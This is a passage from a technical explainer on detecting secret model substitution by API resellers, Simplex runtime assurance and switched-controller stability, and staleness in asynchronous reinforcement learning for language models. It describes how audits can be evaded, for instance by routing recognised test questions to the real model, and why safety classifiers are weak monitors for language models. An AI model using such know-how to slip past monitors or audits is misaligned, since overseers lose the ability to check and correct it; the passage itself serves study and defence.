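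### Checking companies that resell models

A reseller has a stronger incentive than the developer to substitute a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the Gao test to unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. At one service, the test detected that the models sold as "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o mini" both answered mathematics and science questions differently from the official models. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, because the result covers only the prompts in the sample.

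Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tried to identify the model instead. They trained classifiers on features of replies from 24 official models, such as the number of reasoning steps and whether the answer was right. They then asked ten commercial gateways 55 questions each, repeating every question five times. The classifier recognised 97 per cent of replies from OpenAI's own service as GPT-5. Among the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the figure ranged from 13 to 97 per cent.

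A gateway that adds its own instructions could also lower the score, so Lin and colleagues looked for other signs. Each model has its own prompt cache, so switching between models during a conversation should reduce the share of text the service can reuse. In 25-turn conversations with GPT-4o, OpenAI reported reusing 49 per cent of the input, while one gateway reported only 4 per cent. The same gateway often forgot facts from early in the conversation. Switching would explain both results, but so would cutting off old messages to save money.

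### When only some requests change

A provider that replaces only some replies is much harder to catch. If a share ρ of replies comes from a substitute model, the distance in the Gao test is multiplied by ρ². With a fifth of the replies replaced, only 4 per cent of the distance remains. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that at this share the test detected an 8-bit substitute hardly more often than it raised false alarms. About one fortieth of the distance would have remained at the peak of Anthropic's misrouting, when ρ was 0.16, and less than one ten-thousandth in early August.

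A dishonest provider can also recognise test questions and send them to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes this harder by asking each question only once. The tester scores the service's answer and finds its rank among many answers from the reference model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The method is meant for models with published weights, so it cannot check Claude or GPT.

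Detection is also harder because providers legitimately use different settings. One may use a higher temperature, another may discourage repetition, and few document these choices. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) set the alarm threshold high enough to allow for such differences. At that threshold, its adapted versions of the Gao test and the rank test detected nothing with 200 requests and a tenth of the replies replaced.

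Their own method distinguishes a changed setting, which shifts all of a provider's replies a little, from a substitute model, which makes a few replies very unusual. It measures how improbable each reply is under the claimed model, finds the temperature at which the batch looks most normal, and counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable. It raises an alarm if the count in 200 replies exceeds a threshold of five to eight, depending on the model and settings. With a tenth of the replies replaced, the method detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. For each of 26 honest endpoints, at most 7 per cent of audits raised a false alarm.

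The method's main weakness is that it rarely detects the most common kind of switch, in which a model is replaced with its previous release. When the developer served the previous release itself, with default settings and long replies, Mei and colleagues detected the switch at most 7 per cent of the time, even with a quarter of the replies replaced. The method also raised an alarm in most audits of a provider that openly adds its own system prompt, so an alarm is not proof of fraud.

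### Watching an endpoint over time

A customer who only wants to know whether a service has changed since yesterday can use much cheaper tests. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour and requested one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared the averages from one 24-hour period with those from the next. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of further training. Checking hourly costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the Gao test.

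Over four months the researchers watched 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. Almost all involved models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints changed. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware. The researchers asked four providers to find out what had happened, but two did not reply and two declined to give details. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway, return the probabilities that the method uses.

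*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes using only the text of a model's replies. The method uses prompts after which the two most probable tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero a model should always choose the most probable token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny numerical fluctuations make it alternate unpredictably between them. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. Three identical replies to one prompt are weak evidence of a change, because an unbroken tie produces them a quarter of the time. If five such prompts each give three identical replies, chance is an unlikely explanation, because unbroken ties would produce that result only about 1 time in 1,000.

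The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters. In a larger survey, about a fifth of the endpoints had no usable prompts.

Both methods work best when a change affects every request. During Anthropic's first fault, a check of 15 requests would have included a misrouted one only about 11 per cent of the time, and a single odd token would not have raised an alarm. At the peak, a check would have included two or three misrouted requests.

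The strongest guarantee requires the provider to offer it. Some recent processors have a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area that can issue a signed record of the code and weights running inside it. Cai and colleagues tested one with a small Llama model and found that it reduced the number of tokens per second by less than 3 per cent under heavy use. The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. Such a record would expose a secret substitute, but it would not have revealed the fault in how Anthropic's servers found the most probable tokens, because the servers were running the software that Anthropic had installed.

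## Switching between a learned controller and a verified one

Anthropic found its misrouted requests weeks after they began, but in an aircraft or a robot, finding a fault afterwards may be too late. A *controller* is the part of a machine that reads the sensors and sets the motors, valves or control surfaces, often many times a second. A neural network can outperform a hand-written controller, but nobody can check what it will do in every situation. Control engineers developed the *Simplex architecture* for using components they don't fully trust. It lets the network act only while a simple, proven controller could still recover from the network's next action, and otherwise the simple controller takes over.

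Lui Sha set out the idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In Foo's summary, from slides of the same title, Sha argues that reliability depends less on many different components than on a simple core that secures the critical functions. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the result as a system that keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of another. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers and to upgrade control software on running machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies Simplex to deep learning.

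### The recoverable region

The *state* of a machine is everything needed to predict what it will do next, such as its position and speed. Some states are unsafe, such as touching an obstacle. The *recoverable region* is the largest set of states that meets two conditions:

- It contains no unsafe state.
- If the machine is in the region and the safe controller acts, the next state is in the region too.

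From anywhere in the region, the safe controller can therefore keep the machine safe indefinitely.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a small simulated rover whose safe controller brakes as hard as it can. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Its top speed is 0.8 metres per second and its maximum deceleration 1.6 metres per second squared, so it can always stop within 0.2 metres. Phan and colleagues also want it to stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and they add 0.01 metres for obstacles that stick out between two sensors. The rover's state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least

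0.2 + v²/(2 × 1.6) + 0.01 metres

away. That is 0.41 metres at top speed and 0.26 metres at half speed.

### One decision period

The rover's controller acts every tenth of a second. In each period, the learned controller proposes an acceleration, and the monitor simulates its effect on the rover for one period. If the resulting state is recoverable, the rover applies the proposed acceleration. Otherwise, the safe controller takes over at once.

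Suppose the rover is moving at top speed towards an obstacle 0.47 metres away, and the learned controller outputs a command to keep going. The current state is recoverable, but a tenth of a second later the obstacle would be only 0.39 metres away, less than the 0.41 metres needed for recovery. The safe controller therefore brakes now, and the rover stops 0.27 metres from the obstacle. If the distance had been 0.50 metres, the monitor would have allowed the move and checked again in the next period.

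This test keeps the rover safe however bad the learned controller is, provided that the sensors are accurate, the simulation is correct and the monitor finishes in time. The rover starts in the recoverable region, and in each period either the learned controller's action keeps it there or the safe controller's does. If engineers cannot predict a machine's response exactly, the monitor can calculate every state the machine might reach within one period and switch to the safe controller if any of them lies outside the region.

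Recovery is harder to guarantee when an action cannot be undone. Phan and colleagues also simulated an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes, whose safe controller can only turn the pump off. Insulin already in the body keeps lowering the patient's blood sugar, so even when the reading is normal, it may be too late for turning off the pump to prevent dangerously low blood sugar. The monitor therefore has to simulate the patient's blood sugar with the pump off, up to the point where it starts to rise again, and check that it never falls below 4 millimoles per litre.

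Engineers often cannot calculate the largest possible safe region, so they use a smaller one that they can prove. This keeps the machine safe, but the verified controller takes over from the learned one earlier than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in mobile robots by switching among several verified controllers, which lets the learned controller operate in a larger region. In tests, the robot stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults and when its main controller was a network trained to imitate examples.

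### How two stable controllers can be unstable together

A controller is stable if, used on its own, it brings the machine back to its target after a disturbance. Alternating between two stable controllers can still drive the machine further and further from the target.

The standard example comes from Branicky (1998), in *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems*. Let x₁ and x₂ be two deviations from the target, such as errors in position and speed, and let x₁′ and x₂′ be their rates of change. The two controllers produce these movements:

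| | Rate of change of x₁ | Rate of change of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Controller A | x₁′ = −x₁ + 10x₂ | x₂′ = −100x₁ − x₂ |
| Controller B | x₁′ = −x₁ + 100x₂ | x₂′ = −10x₁ − x₂ |

The coefficients in each row form a two-by-two matrix. TU Delft's *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems*, a set of lecture slides, gives the eigenvalues of both matrices as −1 ± 31.6i. The −1 means that deviations die away, so either controller is stable on its own. The 31.6 means that the deviations oscillate as they shrink, completing a cycle about every 0.2 seconds.

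With x₁ plotted horizontally and x₂ vertically, the state spirals inwards along an ellipse that is about three times as tall as it is wide under A, and about three times as wide as it is tall under B. Suppose the system uses A when x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs and B when they have the same sign. Starting from x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, A carries the state to the bottom of its ellipse, where x₂ is about −3. B then carries it to the left end of a larger ellipse, where x₁ is about −9. After one full cycle around the origin, the deviation is 82 times as large as at the start.

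With the opposite rule, the deviation falls to less than 1 per cent of its original size in the same time. Both rules use the same controllers, so testing each controller alone would not reveal which rule is dangerous.

### How long to wait between switches

Engineers analyse this problem with a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like measure that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls while its controller is acting. A switch does not change the machine's state, but the new controller has its own measure, which may be higher at that state than the old controller's. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2013) describes a switch as injecting energy, which then needs time to dissipate.

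Suppose that a switch can multiply the measure by at most μ, and that between switches the measure shrinks at rate λ, so that a fraction e^(−λt) remains after t seconds. After N switches in t seconds, the measure is at most

μᴺ · e^(−λt)

times its starting value. If the system switches every τ seconds on average, N is about t/τ, and the expression becomes e^((ln μ/τ − λ)t). This shrinks towards zero if

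τ > ln μ / λ.

With μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, the average time between switches must exceed about 2.8 seconds. If the system switches every two seconds, the measure can grow by 47 per cent from one switch to the next. If it switches every three seconds, the measure shrinks by at least 11 per cent. In Branicky's example, μ is 10 and λ is 2, so the required time is 1.15 seconds, but the dangerous rule switches about every 0.05 seconds.

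The time between switches is the *dwell time*. In *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, Hespanha and Morse proved that a long enough average dwell time guarantees stability, even if the system occasionally switches in quick succession. Those quick switches can still do harm in the short term. If μ = 4, three of them could multiply the measure by 64, and an aircraft might crash before it settled. An average is a weaker restriction than a fixed minimum, and *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) shows that a dwell time long enough to guarantee stability as a minimum may be too short as an average.

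The formula is a sufficient condition, and many systems remain stable when they switch faster than it allows. If a single measure falls under both controllers, μ is 1 and ln μ is zero, so the system can switch at any rate. Another option is to check the measures directly. Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, proved that deviations stay bounded if, each time a controller takes over, its measure is lower than when that controller last gave up control.

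These proofs matter because simulations can miss a dangerous sequence of switches. In *Studies in Hybrid Systems*, Branicky (1995) analysed a type of aircraft control system that switches between following the pilot's commands and limiting the angle at which the wing meets the air. Engineers had previously checked the stability of such systems only with extensive simulation, and Branicky proved it for a realistic set of cases.

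### Hysteresis and bumpless transfer

A rover about to hit a rock can't wait 2.8 seconds before it brakes, so the switch to the verified controller has to happen immediately. Any waiting must come before the switch back to the learned controller.

One way to delay the return is *hysteresis*, which means using a different threshold for switching in each direction. Peet's lecture slides use a thermostat as an example. If the heating comes on at 19 degrees and goes off at 21, it does not keep switching on and off around 20. Phan and colleagues' rover brakes when an obstacle would come within 0.41 metres at top speed, but the learned controller regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. From that distance, the rover cannot trigger the monitor again for at least four periods.

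Hespanha and Morse studied a hysteresis rule for switching among several controllers. The system keeps an error score for each controller and switches only if another controller's score, multiplied by 1 + h, is no higher than the current one's. With h = 0.2, a controller with a score of 5 can replace one with a score of 6 or more. They proved that this rule limits the average rate of switching even when the sensors are noisy. Raising h from 0.2 to 0.5 more than doubles the guaranteed average time between switches, but the system then takes longer to leave a controller that has become the worse choice.

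During rapid switching, or *chattering*, every step still keeps the machine in the recoverable region, so the Simplex safety proof holds. But the machine may shake, wear out its motors or make no progress.

Even a single switch can cause a jolt. If an autopilot is holding an aircraft's elevator at 2 degrees when a second controller takes over and commands 6, the elevator jumps by 4 degrees, although either setting might have been fine if the aircraft had reached it gradually. *Bumpless transfer* prevents this by preparing the incoming controller. Many controllers keep a running total of past errors, which can drift far from a sensible value while the controller is not in use. Engineers can set that total so that the controller's first output is also 2 degrees and its later outputs move smoothly to the setting it calculates. They can also blend the two controllers' outputs briefly, but in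 an emergency this delays the recovery, so the monitor has to act earlier.

### Retraining while the safe controller is in charge

In the original Simplex design, the safe controller stayed in charge until a person re-enabled the other controller. That made sense if the learned controller would only repeat its mistake. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture retrains the learned controller while the safe one runs, then returns control to it automatically.

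While the safe controller is in charge, the learned one keeps proposing actions that the machine does not carry out, as in a shadow test. A simulator predicts the result of each proposed action. The training algorithm heavily penalizes unrecoverable actions and rewards the others by how well they serve the task. The learned controller regains control when the state is far enough from danger, as with the rover, or when a simulation of the next ten steps shows that it would not trigger the monitor.

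The penalty was essential. A simpler approach is to replace each unrecoverable action during training with a safe one and have the network learn from the replacement. Phan and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. Networks trained only on the safe replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, after an average of about 15 steps out of a possible 500, while those trained with the penalty never did. A network that never receives a bad score for a dangerous action doesn't learn to avoid it, and comes to depend on the monitor.

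The rover made 10,000 runs, and the safe controller took over in 456 of them, for a total of about 71,000 steps. The learned controller received one training update at each of those steps. The researchers then tested the learned controller without the monitor on 1,000 new runs and compared it with controllers that had only continued their ordinary training.

| Controller | Reached the target | Proposed an unrecoverable action | Ran out of time |
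|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 865 | 100 | 35 |
| After 71,000 retraining updates | 970 | 8 | 22 |
| After 71,000 more ordinary updates | 668 | 108 | 224 |
| After 3 million more ordinary updates | 879 | 78 | 43 |

Retraining was probably more efficient because it concentrated on situations near the edge of the recoverable region, where the controller had gone wrong, while ordinary training restarted from random positions, most of them harmless. The size of the advantage is uncertain, since the drop to 668 shows how much a controller can vary from one point in its training to another. The obstacles were also in the same places during training and testing.

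The insulin controller improved even more. The safe controller had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. But Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained the initial controller, which left plenty of room for improvement. All of these results come from simulations in which the monitor had a correct model of the machine.

Retraining produces new weights, so each time control returns to the learned controller, the system also switches to an untested model. Simplex can tolerate this because its safety proof does not depend on the learned controller. The rover still needs its monitor because eight unrecoverable proposals remained.

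### Runtime assurance in aircraft and vehicles

Engineers use the term *runtime assurance* for Simplex and related methods that keep a system safe while it operates, without requiring proof in advance that every component is safe. The main aviation standard is ASTM International's F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. The current edition (2021) is mainly for unmanned aircraft and covers any function, including machine learning, that has not gone through the usual aviation checks.

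The standard sets two boundaries. The aircraft must never cross the outer one, and crossing the inner one makes the monitor start a recovery function. The gap between them must be wide enough for the system to detect the problem, then choose, start and carry out a recovery function. The designer may use the system only where a monitor can detect the danger and a recovery function can deal with it. For example, a monitor provides no protection if it detects a stall when the aircraft is too close to the ground to recover.

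ASTM requires designers to prevent harmful jolts during a switch, which is close to a requirement for bumpless transfer. It only recommends that they prevent chattering and set an acceptable rate of false alarms. It also advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed main controller. With runtime assurance, developers can upgrade the unverified function after certification with fewer changes to the approval, because the verified parts still limit what it can do.

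The best-established example in flight is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters. When a crash into the ground is imminent, an autopilot takes control from the pilot, flies a recovery manoeuvre and hands control back once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain. The unverified component is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The system therefore supports the basic pattern, but does not show how well a monitor would work with a neural network, which may fail in ways a pilot would not. The standard's other worked examples include an autopilot based on machine learning.

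Recent research extends the pattern beyond steering and braking. A driverless car can avoid every collision and still fail at its task, for instance by taking a turn that leaves too little fuel to reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether each high-level command leaves the rest of the mission possible. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to perception, the task of working out what is around the machine. A braking rule gives no protection if the software has not detected the obstacle. The paper also warns that running several similar learned components side by side may not help, because they can share the same faults.

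### What carries over to language models

Anthropic's fallback from Fable to Opus resembles Simplex, with a classifier as the monitor and a less capable model as the safe controller, but language models usually lack the three things Simplex's safety proof requires.

Chat systems have no measurement of the state that determines whether a reply is dangerous. The software has an exact copy of the conversation, but the danger depends on things outside it, such as what the user intends, already knows and will do with the answer. There is also no equation for predicting the state after the next reply, whereas an engineer can calculate where a rover will be in a tenth of a second.

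Without a measured state, nobody can prove where the recoverable region ends, and a safety classifier can only estimate the danger. ASTM would not accept such a classifier as a monitor without evidence that it was reliable enough for the hazard, because the safety of the whole system depends on the monitor. Some of an agent's actions, like an overdose of insulin, also can't be undone by switching models afterwards. For example, a later model can't retrieve a confidential file that the agent has already emailed to a stranger.

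Finally, nobody has proved that the fallback model, Opus, gives safe answers, and two language models trained on similar data may share weaknesses. The nearest equivalent to braking is refusing to answer or stopping the agent. A program can do either reliably, but neither is always safe. An agent stopped halfway through moving a customer database may leave records split between the old and new systems, and a person in distress may be worse off with no reply.

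The dwell-time formula doesn't transfer either, because μ and λ can't be calculated without an accepted measure of a conversation's distance from its target, and none exists. Its underlying advice, to leave a model quickly when it looks dangerous and wait before returning to it, is still useful. Sticky routing after a fallback has a similar effect, and an operator could also run a shadow test of the main model before returning the conversation to it. The closest counterpart to bumpless transfer is choosing what to pass on at a handoff.

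Simplex fits language models much better when a program can check the output. Suppose a model writes a fast program to sort a list. A few lines of verified code can check that the result is in order and contains the same items, and switch to a slow but proven sorting method if either check fails. *GURU* (2026) applies this idea to engineering and operations. Learned agents propose actions, a rules engine decides whether to accept them, and validated software, such as an algorithm for avoiding other aircraft, provides the fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to large general-purpose models in physical machines. Because complete verification of such systems isn't feasible, it proposes limiting what the model is allowed to do while the system runs.

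An agent that spends money could work under the same kind of limit. Suppose an account holds $1,000 and the owner has to pay $400 in rent on Friday. A simple program can approve a purchase only if at least $400 would remain, and otherwise block all further spending. The state is the balance, subtraction predicts the next state, and buying nothing is a safe fallback as long as no one else can withdraw money. If the agent tries to spend $650, the program blocks it because only $350 would be left. This guarantees that the owner can pay the rent, but the agent could still waste the other $600.

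## Changing the model while it is being trained on its own output

The simulated rover in the previous section could retrain its learned controller because a safe controller drove in the meantime. A language model that learns from its own answers has no such backup, because the model being updated also generates its own training data. Each update is therefore a model switch that changes the next batch of training data, and in some systems the switch happens in the middle of an answer.

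### How a model learns from its own answers

In reinforcement learning for language models, the policy (the model being trained) generates several answers to each prompt, and a program scores them, for example by checking the final number in a mathematics problem. GRPO, a widely used method, compares each score with the average for the same prompt. If right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. GRPO rescales these differences to get each answer's *advantage*. It then updates the model to make the tokens in above-average answers more likely and the tokens in below-average ones less likely. The updated model generates the next batch of answers.

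The calculation assumes that the model being updated wrote the answers, which makes the data *on-policy*. If a different version wrote them, such as an older one, the data are *off-policy*, and training may correct habits that the current model no longer has.

### Why generation and training run on separate machines

In the simplest system, all processors write answers, then all update the weights, and the cycle repeats. This wastes time because answers differ greatly in length and all the processors must wait for the longest to finish. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, found that the output of a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100 processor rose almost in proportion to the number of answers it wrote at once, up to about 128. As the short answers finish, each processor is left with a few long ones and works far below capacity.

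Developers can keep the processors busier by generating enough answers at once for several updates. Only the first update then uses answers from the current model. In a round of 32 updates, the last uses answers from a model 31 updates old. Piché and colleagues found that their alternating system worked with at most 32 updates per round, and that training diverged with 64.

An *asynchronous* system instead divides the processors into two groups. One writes answers continuously, and the other updates the weights whenever it has a full batch. Neither group waits for the other, but the weights change while an answer is being written or is waiting in the queue. An answer's *staleness*, or lag, is the number of updates between the version that wrote it and the version being trained on it. The two groups also run different software, which can calculate slightly different probabilities from the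 same weights.

### New weights in the middle of an answer

PipelineRL limits staleness with *in-flight weight updates*. After every training update, the machines generating text pause briefly, load the new weights and continue their unfinished answers. In one experiment, Piché and colleagues changed the weights after the first 128 tokens and then every 64 tokens, so an answer of 2,048 tokens contained text from about 30 versions of the model.

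In a comparison at three stages of training, the probabilities used to generate these mixed answers stayed close to those of the newest version alone, whereas those for answers written entirely by an old version differed more as the lag grew. Only the beginning of a mixed answer is old, and its last tokens come from nearly current weights.

Each in-flight update hands a partly generated output from one version of the model to the next. Handoffs between Haiku and Opus greatly reduced quality, but successive versions in training differ by only one small update.

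When the new version takes over, PipelineRL also keeps the intermediate results that the old one computed for the earlier tokens. This saves time and, in the same experiment, only slightly increased the difference from the newest version. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system that discards these results and recomputes them with the new weights. In *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each machine finishes its current small batch before it loads new weights. No answer then mixes versions, but the paper claims stability only when the lag is small.

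### Correcting for the version that wrote the answer

Suppose the old version gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the new one gives it 0.30. The new version would choose that token 1.5 times as often, so the algorithm gives the example 1.5 times the weight. This factor is the *importance ratio*,

ρ = π(token | preceding text) ÷ μ(token | preceding text),

where μ is the policy that wrote the answer and π is the one being trained. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios of its tokens.

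Small differences compound across tokens. If the new version gives each token in a 1,000-token answer a probability 1 per cent higher than the old version did, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If each probability is 1 per cent lower, the ratio is about 1/23,000. The ratio becomes this extreme only when all the differences are in the same direction. If each one is randomly up or down, they mostly cancel, and the ratio typically stays between about 0.7 and 1.4.

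One answer with a huge ratio can drown out the rest of the batch. The *effective sample size* measures this. For N answers with weights w, it is

(Σw)² ÷ (N · Σw²),

which equals 1 when all the weights are the same. If 99 answers have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the result is 0.04, so the 100 answers are worth about four.

Many algorithms therefore use each token's ratio separately instead of multiplying them. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows when this shortcut is valid. If each ratio is 1 + δ and the δs are small, the product is approximately 1 plus their sum. For ten tokens whose ratios are all 1.01, the product is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.10, but for 1,000 such tokens the product is about 21,000 and the approximation is 11.

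*Truncation* caps the ratio at a fixed value, which was 5 in PipelineRL's experiments. *Masking* discards an answer or token whose ratio is above the limit. Both make the updates less erratic but introduce a small systematic error.

*Clipping* limits how far the model can move on one batch. If r is the ratio between the policy's current probability for a token and its probability before the batch, and A is the advantage, the algorithm maximises

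min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where clip keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 and a good answer, training can raise a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.36, but a further rise brings no benefit.

Clipping works badly on stale data if the algorithm measures r from the version that wrote the answer, because that ties the new model to an outdated one. AReaL instead measures r from a recent version and corrects for the answer's age with a separate ratio. It also sets a maximum staleness, and takes in new prompts more slowly when answers would otherwise exceed that limit by the time the trainer uses them.

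Fu and colleagues tested both measures by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different staleness limits. The table gives its scores on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Maximum staleness (training steps) | Ordinary clipping | Clipping around a recent version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
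| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

With AReaL's clipping, a lag of up to eight steps lowered the score by at most a point, and training ran more than twice as fast as without lag. With ordinary clipping, the score was lower at four steps than at eight or sixteen, so individual runs probably vary a lot.

A system can also discard answers that are too old. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the staleness that builds up while the model writes an answer from that which builds up while the answer waits for the trainer. Its method sets the amount to discard according to how full the queue is, and selects which answers to discard by their staleness. On mathematics problems, this gave better results than unfiltered asynchronous training and kept most of its gain in speed.

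### How much time it saves

Fu and colleagues compared AReaL with a version of their own system in which generation and training took turns.

| Model size and task | Hours, taking turns | Hours, AReaL | Score, taking turns | Score, AReaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, mathematics | 41.0 | 14.8 | 42.0 | 42.2 |
| 7 billion, mathematics | 57.7 | 25.4 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| 14 billion, programming | 48.8 | 21.9 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
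| 32 billion, programming | 51.1 | 31.1 | 61.2 | 61.0 |

The largest speedup is a factor of 2.77, for the smallest model. Compared with verl, an established system in which the two stages also take turns, it is 2.3. Most of the speedup probably comes from running the two stages at once, since interrupting answers to load new weights made generation only 12 to 17 per cent faster.

PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as the alternating system on 128 processors. This figure is partly an estimate, because Piché and colleagues calculated the alternating system's speed from smaller runs. They also found that the model learned as much from each answer as it did in alternating training with 8 or 16 updates per round. Although some tokens were very old, the effective sample size was similar to that of the run with 8 updates.

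In-flight updates may also produce a better final model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that they raised the level at which performance plateaus, which few other design choices did. The paper attributes the gain to data that stay closer to on-policy. Maximum lags of four and eight updates worked equally well.

### When training collapses

Training can improve a model for hours and then ruin it within a few updates. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the conditions that cause this in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They trained two small Llama models on mathematics without correcting for staleness. They varied the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the number of updates before the machines generating text received new weights. The table shows how many updates each run lasted before its reward collapsed.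 The results were identical for both models.

| Updates between weight transfers | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of the learning rate and the interval between transfers. Doubling the interval roughly halved the highest safe learning rate. Among the runs that collapsed, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate.

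A developer who lowers the learning rate after a collapse may only postpone the next one. With 32 updates between transfers, lowering the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ delayed the collapse from update 32 to update 320. A slightly lower rate, 8 × 10⁻⁸, kept the larger model stable for about 1,400 updates. Some runs that later collapsed improved at first, even on test problems, so early gains did not show that a run was stable. Song and colleagues also monitored whether successive updates pushed the weights in similar directions. Near the boundary between stable and unstable settings, this measure rose only around the time of the collapse.

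The reported numbers are imprecise. The researchers recorded a collapse only at a weight transfer, so with 32 updates between transfers, it could have begun up to 31 updates before they recorded it. They also ran most settings only once. The larger Qwen3-8B trained for twice as long before collapsing at each unstable learning rate, so every model needs its own calibration.

### The same weights in different software

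Data can be off-policy even without any lag. The software that writes text and the software that trains the model add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they can compute different probabilities for the same text. A similar mismatch in August 2025 led two parts of Anthropic's servers to compute different most probable tokens. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trace most of the mismatch between training and text generation to BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, which can represent very large and very small numbers but has few digits of precision. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. In FP16, an older format with a narrower range, it is about 1.001. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

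To test the effect on training, Qi and colleagues chose 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model solved between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. A sound training method should bring the model's accuracy on these problems close to 100 per cent. With BF16, ordinary GRPO peaked at 73 per cent in one software package and 84 per cent in another, then collapsed. Truncating each token's ratio raised the peaks to 82 and 88 per cent but did not prevent the collapse. Masking whole answers kept training stable and reached 95 per cent, but training was slow. With FP16, even a simple algorithm reached 99 per cent.

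In the runs that collapsed, the mismatch grew beforehand, so developers could use it as an early warning. Correcting the ratios also leaves what Qi and colleagues call a *deployment gap*, because training improves the model as the training software computes it, but customers get the model as the text-writing software computes it. They argue that the gap is partly why the best BF16 method scored 34 per cent on AIME24, compared with 39 per cent for FP16.

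*Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes that precision is the root cause. In its experiments, FP16 runs collapsed much as BF16 runs did, and lowering the learning rate on a schedule triggered by the length of the model's answers stabilised both. Both papers may be partly right, since coarser rounding makes the initial mismatch larger and a high learning rate may let it grow. FP16 is easy to try, but it isn't guaranteed to prevent collapse.

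### Models that send words to internal experts

Many large language models are *mixtures of experts*. In each layer, a small router sends every token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Unlike the routers discussed earlier, these choose among parts of one model. If a router scores two experts almost equally, a tiny rounding difference can change which one processes the token, and the output may change substantially.

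In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often the routers in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model choose different experts under training and inference software. They passed the model's answers to 2,048 mathematics problems through both, using the same weights. About 10 per cent of the routers chose different experts, and 94 per cent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Training can then adjust experts that were not used to generate the answer.

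A remedy called *routing replay* records which experts the model used while generating text and makes the training software use the same ones. The table shows the best average score on four mathematics tests during each run of up to 180 steps.

| Starting model and updates per batch | GRPO alone | Collapsed at step | GRPO with routing replay | Collapsed at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, one update | 62.2 | 60 | 71.8 | – |
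| Base model, one update | 61.7 | 105 | 70.7 | – |
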